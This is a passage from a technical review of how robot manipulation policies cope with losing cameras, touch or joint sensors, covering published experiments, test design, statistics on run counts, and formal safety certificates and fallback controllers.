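| 2 mm | 98.2% | 99.0% |
| 5 mm | 97.0% | 98.0% |
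| 10 mm | 97.2% | 89.0% |
| 20 mm | 96.0% | 47.0% |

A real encoder fault would usually affect both the policy's input and the controller, so the small loss in the main test understates the danger. The policy can use vision to locate the arm, but a controller with wrong joint values can still move the arm to the wrong place.

At the same middle severity, moving a fixed camera about 20 degrees around the workspace did the most damage, cutting average success to 44.8%. Training on camera changes helped only with the changes it covered. Across all severities, it raised one network's success with a moved fixed camera from 59.0% to 78.7%, but success with a displaced wrist camera barely changed, at 73.0% without the training and 72.3% with it.

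### Policies that rely too much on joint readings

A policy that ignores the arm's reported position is unaffected by errors in it, but other policies depend on it heavily. *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* describes a robot trained to put a pen into a holder on a table 80 cm high. With position readings as input, the policy succeeded in all 30 trials at that height and in none at 72 or 90 cm. When the researchers shifted the reported hand height to cancel the change in table height, it succeeded in all 30 trials at both new heights.

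The policy had learned to act at a particular hand height, which worked only because the table never moved in training. Without the position input, and with two wide-angle wrist cameras, it succeeded 30 times at 72 cm and 29 times at 90 cm, so the cameras supplied enough information.

Removing the input works only if the policy outputs movements relative to the hand's current position and has a good view of the task. Policies that output absolute positions, or joint angles whether absolute or relative, never succeeded at a new table height. With only an overhead camera, success at new heights was about 22%. When the policy had wide-angle wrist cameras, adding the overhead camera made it worse. With the table at 100 cm, success was zero with the overhead camera and 100% without it, because the overhead image changed with the table height while the wrist images stayed much the same.

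These results are compatible with those of Cui and colleagues. Random errors of a few centimetres in familiar scenes average out over time and leave the visual cues intact, but a table 8 or 10 cm from its usual height produces a constant mismatch in a scene unlike any in training. The variety of the demonstrations probably matters too, because if objects hardly move in training, joint readings predict the right action almost as well as images do.

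In *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to training. Hand position and gripper opening are given by a few numbers, while the useful change in an image may cover only a few of its pixels. The network reduces its error faster by using the numbers, so it learns less from vision. Wu and colleagues found much the same in classification networks.

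Their remedy, GAP, slows learning from proprioception at the moments when the movement changes, such as when an arm stops approaching and starts to grasp. A small network estimates the probability ρ that each moment is part of such a change, and GAP multiplies the learning step for the proprioceptive encoder by λ(1 − ρ), where λ is a constant. They compared it with randomly masking the position input during training:

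| Training | Average success on eight simulated tasks | Successes in 120 real trials |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vision only | 72.6% | 76 |
| Vision and proprioception | 62.8% | 52 |
| The same, with random masking of proprioception | 73.3% | 70 |
| The same, with GAP | 80.7% | 99 |

Adding proprioception to vision lowered success by about 10 points in simulation. Random masking only brought success back to about the level of vision alone. GAP did better than masking on most tasks, but worse on one that involved pushing an object past a wall. The joint readings worked in all these tests, so the results show that the policies used both inputs better, but not how each would perform if an encoder failed.

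### Losing touch, or relying on it

Touch sensors measure contact that fingers and objects often hide from cameras. In *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras*, Yang, Tangri and colleagues (2026) trained policies for a real arm with a pressure-sensitive pad on each finger. All the policies had a fixed view of the scene and a head-height view. For three tasks, they used the same demonstrations to train separate policies with the wrist camera, touch, both or neither. The table gives successes in 60 trials.

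| Task | Neither | Wrist camera | Touch | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take a marker out of an opaque bag | 13 | 30 | 49 | 43 |
| Insert a plug | 9 | 20 | 28 | 30 |
| Wipe a whiteboard | 13 | 28 | 43 | 39 |

Each policy is trained for its own set of sensors, so the differences between policies estimate how much each sensor's information helps. In the bag task, touch adds 36 successes when the wrist camera is missing but only 13 when it is present, so the two sensors can partly replace each other.

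Touch mattered much less when the cameras already showed what the robot needed. The robot placed a rigid block in a box in 15 of 25 trials both with and without touch. Yang and colleagues trained each policy only once, so small differences are uncertain, including the slightly lower scores with both sensors than with touch alone. They also never removed a sensor from a policy that had trained with it.

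*CoTacWAM* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy that uses a head camera, a wrist camera and two touch pads. Training drops the wrist view, one pad or both pads. A mask marks what is missing, so the policy can distinguish a dead pad from a working one that is touching nothing.

Without the wrist view, this policy wiped a whiteboard in 70% of trials and moved a piece of tofu in 75%, with 20 trials per task. Three other policies with touch sensors failed every time. The specialist that Yang and colleagues trained succeeded at wiping without a wrist camera in 43 of 60 trials. The three policies therefore probably failed because they used the remaining sensors badly, although the robots and test conditions were different.

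A policy can also benefit from touch that it has only in training. *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) reports that a policy trained with touch but run without it averaged 72.5% success on real tasks, while one that never had touch averaged 50.0%. With the camera images at half brightness, the rates were 66.3% and 38.8%, and a policy with working touch sensors reached 73.8%. A policy trained only on cameras can therefore perform well below what is possible with cameras alone at run time.

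*Multi-Resolution Tactile Imitation Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Manipulation* (2026) removes a fast touch sensor's data from half of the training sequences, then runs the robot without that sensor but keeps a slower one.

Some tasks still need live contact readings. *GPT-6-Astra Understands Touch and Outperform Vision--Tactile--Language--Action Models* (2026) tested a robot that inserts a tube into a hole. The robot succeeded 99% of the time with touch and 31% without it, when it still had vision and proprioception. In one example, the robot with touch met an obstruction, tried other angles and finished at step 191, while the robot without touch was still trying at step 300.

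### Why the stage of the task matters

The same sensor can be essential for one movement and unnecessary for the next. In MAIL-Bench, GR00T with MINT could finish some tasks after losing every camera, but usually only once it had made enough progress:

| Task | Scenes solved with all cameras | Kept after losing all vision at 30% | At 45% | At 60% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open a stand mixer | 34 | 65% | 82% | 100% |
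| Open a drawer | 36 | 8% | 31% | 78% |
| Move an object from counter to stove | 40 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Once the gripper holds a drawer handle, the robot mostly has to pull in a known direction, which joint readings can guide. A robot carrying an object to the stove still has to find where to put it down, and only a camera can provide that location. Losing the camera later also leaves less of the task to do, but that alone can't explain why the drawer task recovered so strongly while the stove task stayed at zero.

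The whiteboard experiment separates two stages directly, because Yang and colleagues counted how often the robot picked up the eraser before wiping:

| Sensors, besides the two wider views | Picked up the eraser | Finished wiping after picking it up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 23 of 60 | 13 of 23 |
| Wrist camera | 31 of 60 | 28 of 31 |
| Touch | 48 of 60 | 43 of 48 |
| Both | 42 of 60 | 39 of 42 |

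Either the wrist camera or touch was enough for most of the wiping. During the pickup, touch helped more than the wrist camera did. A robot that loses touch sensing after picking up the eraser might therefore do well if its wrist camera still works, but one that loses it before the grasp could fail many attempts. This comparison is only suggestive, because each policy reached the wiping stage from a different set of successful pickups.

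Lu and colleagues found a similar pattern over much shorter periods. They ran a vision-only policy on a simulated assembly task and, for ten steps at a time, replaced its actions with those of a policy that neglected vision. The switch made almost no difference during a steady forward movement, but it clearly lowered success while the robot was locating the base or fitting the parts together. Shikada and colleagues blanked a two-armed robot's cameras at random, so some of the gaps may have fallen during steady movements and others during a grasp. This could make results from a few trials vary a great deal.

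## How to test a policy against sensor loss, and what can be proved

The damage from losing a sensor depends heavily on when the loss happens, so a test that removes sensors at random moments needs many runs to produce a stable result. A smaller test can be more informative if the tester chooses which sensors to remove and when, and decides in advance what counts as a good outcome.

### A test procedure

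1. List every sensor and everything it depends on, such as its cable, power supply, network switch and driver software.
2. Choose the loss patterns: each sensor alone, then each group that one shared fault would disable together.
3. For each pattern, decide whether the machine should finish the task, slow down or stop.
4. Choose the stages of the task at which the loss begins, for example before a grasp, at first contact and while carrying the object.
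5. Pair every faulty run with a healthy run from the same start.
6. Run a specialist policy for the remaining sensors through the same tests.
7. Report the worst condition beside the average over all conditions.

An arm with a head camera, a wrist camera, a force sensor and joint encoders can lose sensors in 15 combinations. If the wrist camera and force sensor share a cable and the two cameras share a USB hub, a sensible test starts with the four single losses and those two pairs. Without joint encoders the arm can't place its hand accurately, so a controlled stop would count as a success when they fail.

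*Toward the Cognitive–Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes a racing car with a fixed rule for step 3. Five flags record whether the car's inertial sensor, satellite positioning, lidar positioning, wheel speed and separate velocity sensor are available. The car makes an emergency stop if it loses the inertial sensor, the wheel speed or both sources of position. Otherwise, losing the velocity sensor switches it to a degraded mode. Of the 32 combinations of flags, three allow normal driving, three give the degraded mode and 26 stop the car. A tester can check all 32, but the emergency stop still has to work without the missing sensors.

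The way a test removes a camera also affects what it measures:

| Test | Availability flag | What the policy receives | What the test measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero filling | Present | A black image | Whether an unfamiliar image upsets the policy |
| Frozen frame | Present | The last image, over and over | Whether the system notices old data before acting on it |
| True absence | Missing | No image | Whether the policy can use its other sensors once it has been told of the loss |

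A policy can do well on one of these tests and much worse on another, as Feng and colleagues found with masked cameras and black images. A frozen frame can be worse than either. If the last image shows a cup 10 cm ahead of the gripper, the policy may keep pushing forward after the gripper has reached the cup. Jiang and colleagues test true absence, and also withhold the lost camera's later frames from any module that tries to rebuild the view. A machine whose camera driver can freeze or output black frames still needs to be tested with frozen and black frames.

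On a real machine, the software that simulates a fault must run fast enough that it doesn't delay the sensor data. Lambertenghi and colleagues allowed 33 milliseconds to alter each camera image and 200 for each lidar scan. One detailed snow simulation took about 36 seconds per scan, so they wrote a simpler version that took under two milliseconds. They also saved time by testing the most severe version of each fault first and trying milder ones only after a failure. This assumes that milder faults do less harm, but on recorded data, the harm from about a quarter of the camera faults did not increase steadily with severity.

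### Choosing the moment and pairing the runs

MAIL-Bench starts the sensor loss at a set share of the time the policy takes with all sensors working, which makes fast and slow policies comparable. But a loss at 30% may come before the grasp in one scene and after it in another. Triggering the loss on an event, such as the gripper closing, separates the stages of the task more cleanly.

MAIL-Bench restores the starting state, reuses the random seed, and checks that the paired runs don't diverge before the loss. Nobody can restore a real robot this exactly, but marking object positions helps, and alternating healthy and faulty runs spreads slow changes in lighting or wear across both. The healthy run should also replan at the moment the loss would have begun, so that the comparison isolates the effect of the loss.

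Pairing also reduces the number of runs needed. Suppose a policy succeeds from 90 of 100 starts when healthy and from 80 of 100 with a fault. If the two sets of starts are independent, the 10-point drop has a standard error of 5 points. If both tests use the same starts, and the fault turned 12 successes into failures and 2 failures into successes, the standard error is 3.6 points. An unpaired test would need almost twice as many runs for the same precision.

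An average over conditions can hide a dangerous one. In Jiang and colleagues' results, the policy π0.5 kept about 24% of its successes on average over the nine kinds of camera loss, but only 3.8% when all the cameras failed early. The worst result is also the most likely to be partly bad luck. If a policy truly succeeds 80% of the time in each of 12 conditions and gets ten runs in each, there is a one-in-three chance that at least one condition will score 50% or lower. The tester should therefore repeat the worst condition from new starts before drawing conclusions.

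### How many runs are enough

If a policy failed in 1% of runs with a sensor loss, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs would be 0.99^*n*, which first drops below 5% at *n* = 299. No failures in 299 runs therefore supports a failure rate below 1% at 95% confidence. Losing four sensors one at a time, at three onset times each, gives 12 conditions. Running each condition 299 times takes 3,588 runs, or about 120 hours at two minutes a run. Adding the two shared faults from the earlier example raises the total to 5,382 runs.

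These numbers assume that no run fails. A test that allows one failure needs 473 runs per condition to support the same conclusion, and the tester has to choose this plan before starting. The 95% confidence applies to each condition separately. A simple correction that gives 95% confidence in all 12 conclusions together requires 546 runs per condition, or 6,552 in total.

The runs must also be representative and independent. In a deterministic simulator, 299 runs from the same starting state with the same seed count as one run. Retraining the policy restarts the count, because the earlier runs tested a different network.

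A failure rate below 1% here means that the policy fails in fewer than 1% of sensor losses, not of all runs. If the camera fails once every 1,000 hours and the policy fails in fewer than 1% of those cases, camera loss causes a policy failure less than once every 100,000 hours. This assumes that the test conditions match the real failures.

When some runs fail, the Wilson interval gives a range of plausible success rates. For an observed success rate *p̂* in *n* runs, it is

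$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\;z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence. Unlike the simplest textbook interval, it doesn't shrink to a single point when every run succeeds. For results like those of Shikada and colleagues, it gives:

| Successes | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 of 30 | 7% | 2% to 21% |
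| 15 of 30 | 50% | 33% to 67% |
| 0 of 5 | 0% | 0% to 43% |
| 3 of 5 | 60% | 23% to 88% |
| 5 of 5 | 100% | 57% to 100% |

The intervals for the ordinary policy (2 of 30) and the one trained with targeted removal (15 of 30) don't overlap, so the difference under vision loss is clear for this mix of tasks. For five successes in five trials, the more cautious exact binomial interval has a lower limit of 48%.

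Five trials can reveal only very large differences. Under vision loss, the targeted policy pulled out the plug in all five trials and the ordinary policy in none. If the two policies were equally good, a split this extreme would occur less than 1% of the time. But a difference like the targeted policy's rise from three successes to five on this task would occur by chance 44% of the time. Five trials also can't show that a policy is safe, since a policy that fails one time in ten has a 59% chance of passing all five.

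### Certificates for small changes

A certificate is a mathematical guarantee about a network's behaviour. The most common kind covers a norm ball, the set of all inputs within a fixed distance ε of the one received:

$$\pi(o+\delta)=\pi(o)\quad\text{for every }\delta\text{ with }\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon$$

Such certificates came out of research on adversarial attacks, which alter an image slightly to fool a network. A typical limit on the change to each pixel is 8/255 of the brightness range. When a camera goes black, a white pixel changes by the whole range, about 32 times that limit.

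Other certificates limit the combined change to all the pixels, measured as the square root of the sum of their squared changes. If every pixel of an 84 by 84 image has a brightness of 0.5, blanking the image changes it by 0.5 × 84, or 42. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, gave an early certificate of this kind for reinforcement learning with a fixed set of actions. They average each action's estimated value over random noise in the observation, with standard deviation σ. If the best two actions then have values *Q₁* and *Q₂* on a scale from 0 to 1, the best action can't change within a radius of

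$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(Q_1)-\Phi^{-1}(Q_2)\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With values of 0.8 and 0.6 and σ = 0.1, the radius is 0.029. The blank image is about 1,400 times farther away. CROP also bounds the total reward over a limited number of steps, but again only for changes inside a small ball at every step.

If the ball were large enough to contain every possible image, an action that stayed the same for all of them would not depend on the camera at that moment. A policy that needs its camera can't have this property, and it often should act differently after losing the camera.

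Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this by certifying the total reward and letting single actions change. Their policy adds random noise to each observation before acting. If it reaches a given reward with probability *p* when nobody interferes, and the combined change over the whole episode is at most *B*, it still reaches that reward with probability at least

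$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{B}{\sigma}\right)$$

A policy that normally wins 99% of its games is guaranteed to win 91% if *B* equals σ, and 63% if *B* is twice σ. To guarantee even 50% with a single blank frame, σ would have to be about 18 times the brightness range, and noise that strong would hide the picture completely.

The guarantee requires no assumptions about how the game works and holds against an attacker who adapts to the policy. Kumar and colleagues used 10,000 episodes to estimate the reward behind each certificate. In one round of the video game Pong and in a pole-balancing task, the guaranteed reward was higher than the reward an unprotected policy earned under a real attack. The certificates were much less useful in a full game of Pong. A follow-up, *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023), computes a lower bound on the average reward directly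 by optimisation, but the bound still assumes that changes to the observations are limited.

### Certificates for several modalities

*MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) extends certificates to networks with several modalities. It assumes an attacker can alter only a limited number of elements, such as pixels or video frames, in each modality but can set them to any value, which is closer to a hardware fault. MMCert draws many small random samples from each modality, makes a prediction from each sample and takes a vote. If a share *q* of the possible samples avoids every altered element, the attacker can't change the winning label as long as its probability exceeds the runner-up's by at least 2(1 − *q*).

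One test was to identify emotions from 108 video frames and 79,380 audio frames, with five video frames and 1,000 audio frames in each sample. MMCert guaranteed a correct answer for more than 40% of the test cases when eight frames of each kind were altered, but for none when ten were. By the formula, *q* is about 54% with ten altered, so the winning label would need a lead of 93 percentage points. MMCert used 100 random samples, which are too few to establish that lead with the confidence it requires. If a fault corrupts the whole video stream, every sample includes corrupted frames and the required lead is 200 points, which is impossible.

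Deleting frames does less harm than altering them, because the remaining frames are all genuine. With ten frames of each kind deleted, MMCert guaranteed more than 60% of the answers. But a dead camera removes all 108 of its frames, so MMCert can't draw the five it needs. Its guarantees therefore cover gaps in a stream but not the loss of the whole stream. They apply to classification and to labelling the pixels of an image.

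### Checking every combination at one step

Sensor loss is easier to check than an arbitrary small disturbance in one respect, because each sensor is either present or missing. A policy with *M* sensors has 2^*M* − 1 combinations with at least one sensor present, which is 15 for four sensors and 1,023 for ten. For a given set of readings and memory, a program can check exactly whether the policy's action is acceptable by running it on every combination, for example to confirm that a car never steers towards a known obstacle. But each new camera image needs a new check, and no program can go through every possible image.

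*Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (Moayedikia, 2026) gets a statistical guarantee for new readings by treating each combination of available sensors separately. The network outputs a set of possible answers. After training, the method groups held-out examples by availability mask and picks a threshold for each mask so that the set includes the correct answer with at least a chosen probability, such as 90%. When a sensor is missing, the sets grow to maintain that probability. They reached the target probability for every combination in one synthetic and three real tests.

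This guarantee covers a lost sensor, provided future cases with a given mask resemble the held-out cases with that mask. That condition doesn't hold if someone removed the lidar from the held-out examples at random but real lidars fail in dust. *Robust Multimodal Learning via Entropy-Gated Contrastive Fusion* (2025) also covers every combination of missing sensors, and bounds how much a network loses under the worst one. Both methods concern single predictions, whereas a policy makes a long series of decisions.

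The simplest way to guarantee that all 200 steps are right with 95% probability is to add up the chances of error, which limits each step to an error rate of 0.025%. Moayedikia's method would then need at least 3,999 held-out examples for each combination of sensors, or about 60,000 in total for four sensors. Even that wouldn't be enough in closed loop, because the policy's actions after a loss lead to situations unlike those in the held-out examples.

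### From one step to a whole run

If one of four sensors fails during a 200-step run and stays off, there are 4 × 200 = 800 possible failures, and a simulator can run all of them from a given starting state. But if sensors can drop out and return at any step, with at least one always present, each step has 15 possible combinations of working sensors and the run has 15^200, or about 10^235, possible sequences.

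Checking each step separately doesn't avoid the problem, because errors carry over. Suppose that losing a sensor changes each action enough to move the machine by 0.01 units, and that any existing deviation is multiplied by *g* at each step. After *T* steps the deviation can be as large as

$$0.01\times\frac{g^T-1}{g-1}$$

| What happens to a deviation at each step | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
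| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It shrinks by 10% | 0.065 | 0.099 | Just under 0.1 |
| It stays the same | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| It grows by 5% | 0.13 | 2.1 | 26 |

The same error at each step can therefore be harmless or disastrous, depending on how the machine and its controller respond to deviations. Checking the network alone is not enough to determine which.

Reachability analysis tracks a set of possible states. It starts with every allowed starting state, computes a set that contains every state the system could be in one step later, and repeats. If none of the sets computed for the first *H* steps contains an unsafe state, the controller is safe for those *H* steps. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) uses this definition of safety and extends it to unlimited time if the computation reaches an inductive fixed point, a set that the system can't leave once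 inside.

Suppose a car is within 0.1 metres of the centre of its lane when it loses its position sensor, and wind can push it by up to 0.05 metres at each step. If deviations neither grow nor shrink on their own, the car can be up to 0.5 metres off centre after eight steps, so a half-metre margin guarantees safety for only eight steps. If deviations shrink by 10% a step, a car 0.5 metres off centre can be at most 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.5 metres off at the next step, so the car stays within the margin indefinitely.

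These sets usually contain some states that the system can't reach, so a failed check doesn't prove that a controller is unsafe. For sufficiently general systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching, no algorithm can decide safety in every case. A sensor loss makes the sets larger, because they have to include every action the policy might take on its remaining inputs. If those inputs include a camera, finding these actions requires a model of which images can occur in which states, and such models are rarely available.

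### Restricting the pattern of losses

Proofs about missing measurements usually limit how losses can occur. *Observability and controllability analysis of linear systems subject to data losses* (2016) describes the allowed sequences with an automaton, a small diagram of conditions and the permitted moves between them. If a sensor can miss at most three readings in a row, the diagram needs four conditions, for zero, one, two and three consecutive losses so far. One sensor then has about 10^57 allowed sequences over 200 steps, but an analysis can track one set of states for each condition instead of listing the sequences.

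*SAW* (2020), a tool for checking safety, similarly limits failures to *m* in any *K* consecutive runs of a control program, but the failures are missed deadlines and the sensors work perfectly. *A Simulation Framework with Guaranteed Error Bounds* (2025) studies convoys of vehicles that send each other their intended acceleration. When a message is lost, the vehicle behind keeps using the last one it received. The analysis covers both consecutive and random losses, but it treats every loss as temporary. Such rules suit an unreliable network better than a broken sensor, which exceeds any limit on consecutive losses.

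### Barrier certificates with missing measurements

A barrier certificate gives each state a score that is low at the start and high wherever the system is unsafe, which avoids tracking every reachable set. The designer then proves that the controller keeps the score from rising too fast. Suppose the score is never negative, starts at no more than 1, is at least 100 in every unsafe state, and rises by at most 0.02 a step on average. The chance of reaching an unsafe state within 200 steps is then at most (1 + 0.02 × 200)/100, or 5%. This bound grows with the number of steps and reaches 41% at 2,000 steps.

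Akbarzadeh, Mamduhi and Lavaei (2025), in *Safety Controller Synthesis for Stochastic Networked Systems under Communication Constraints*, compute a lower bound on the probability that a system stays safe for a fixed time when its sensor messages arrive late and sometimes not at all, and its commands can also get lost. They test the method on an electrical circuit. The proof requires known linear dynamics and losses that are independent from one step to the next, and it doesn't involve a learned policy.

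Akbarzadeh and colleagues also weaken their treatment of sensor loss by replacing the random arrival of each sensor message with its average. With an arrival rate of 80%, the controller's estimate gives the delayed state a weight of 0.8 at every step, whether or not that message arrived, so the model never includes a run of steps with no measurement. *Safe Packetized Control for Stochastic Constrained Networked Systems* (2026) extends safe control to nonlinear systems described by polynomials, but in its model sensor messages are delayed and only commands can be lost.

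Two other barrier methods apply for a limited time after a sensor stops. *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2021) guarantees safety as long as the error in the estimated state stays within a known limit. During an outage that limit has to grow, and the guarantee ends when no action is safe for every state the system might be in. *Runtime Safety and Reach-avoid Prediction of Stochastic Systems via Observation-aware Barrier Functions* (2025) uses the observations so far to bound the probability of staying safe after the last one. This method suits a total blackout but requires a probabilistic model of how the system moves.

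*Active Localization of Unstable Systems with Coarse Information* (2026) proves that an unstable linear system can recover a lost signal when its sensor reports only whether the state is within a certain region. If the signal disappears, the controller steers the state back into that region, which works as long as the uncertainty is still small enough. The proof doesn't apply to a broken sensor, because it assumes the sensor works throughout.

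### A guarantee for a known list of failed sensors

The closest match to permanent sensor loss comes from Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Fault Tolerant Neural Control Barrier Functions for Robotic Systems*. The designer lists the groups of sensors that could fail. The readings from a failed group can take any value, including zeros or an old reading repeated, and the controller isn't told which group has failed. The method then works as follows:

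1. For each group on the list, a separate Kalman filter estimates the state without that group's sensors.
2. The controller looks for an action that is safe according to all of these estimates.
3. If no such action exists, it compares pairs of estimates that disagree with a further filter that uses neither group.
4. It discards the estimate that lies too far from this third one and looks for a safe action again.

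With four sensor groups, the method needs ten filters, one for each group and one for each of the six pairs of groups. If the method's conditions hold, the robot stays safe with at least a chosen probability, whichever group on the list fails. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the method on a mobile robot avoiding an obstacle and on a spacecraft docking problem.

The method needs known dynamics, and the sensors that remain after removing any two groups must still be able to track the state. Three position sensors meet this requirement if each suffices alone, but two such sensors do not. An arm with one wrist camera and no other view of the space between its fingers doesn't meet it either. The neural network represents the barrier, not the policy, and its training penalises violations only at sampled states. The proof holds only if the trained network also satisfies the barrier conditions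 between those samples.

### Certifying the fallback instead of the policy

None of these guarantees usefully covers a whole run by an image-based policy that has lost its camera. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) describes an alternative, which is to certify the system that can overrule the policy instead of the policy itself. A filter checks each proposed action against a certified set of safe actions, and a certified fallback takes over when an action fails the check. The safety argument does not depend on the learned policy, so a team can retrain or replace the policy without a new proof, as long as the filter, the safe set and the fallback stay the same.

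The filter has to define the whole set of safe actions in advance, because testing proposals one by one isn't enough if the policy can keep submitting new ones. If a test wrongly accepts 1% of unsafe actions and a policy submits 100 of them, the chance that at least one is accepted is 63%, assuming independent errors.

Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Recoverability, Not Invariance*, certify a robot's ability to return to a trusted recovery mode. They compute a region around the recovery mode's path within which deviations shrink exponentially, even with disturbances and an imperfect model. The policy can take any action inside this region, and the robot switches to the recovery mode before it would leave. The proof therefore has to show that deviations shrink under the recovery controller, which is simpler than the policy.

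For sensor loss, the filter and the fallback need certificates that hold without the missing sensor. If a car's recovery mode follows the lane by camera, the region computed with a working camera no longer applies once the camera fails. The designer would need a second recovery mode that runs on the remaining sensors, with its own, usually smaller, region. The car has to be inside that region when the camera fails, so if the camera may fail at any time, the car would have to stay inside it all the time. This could mean lower speeds and wider gaps even when every sensor works.
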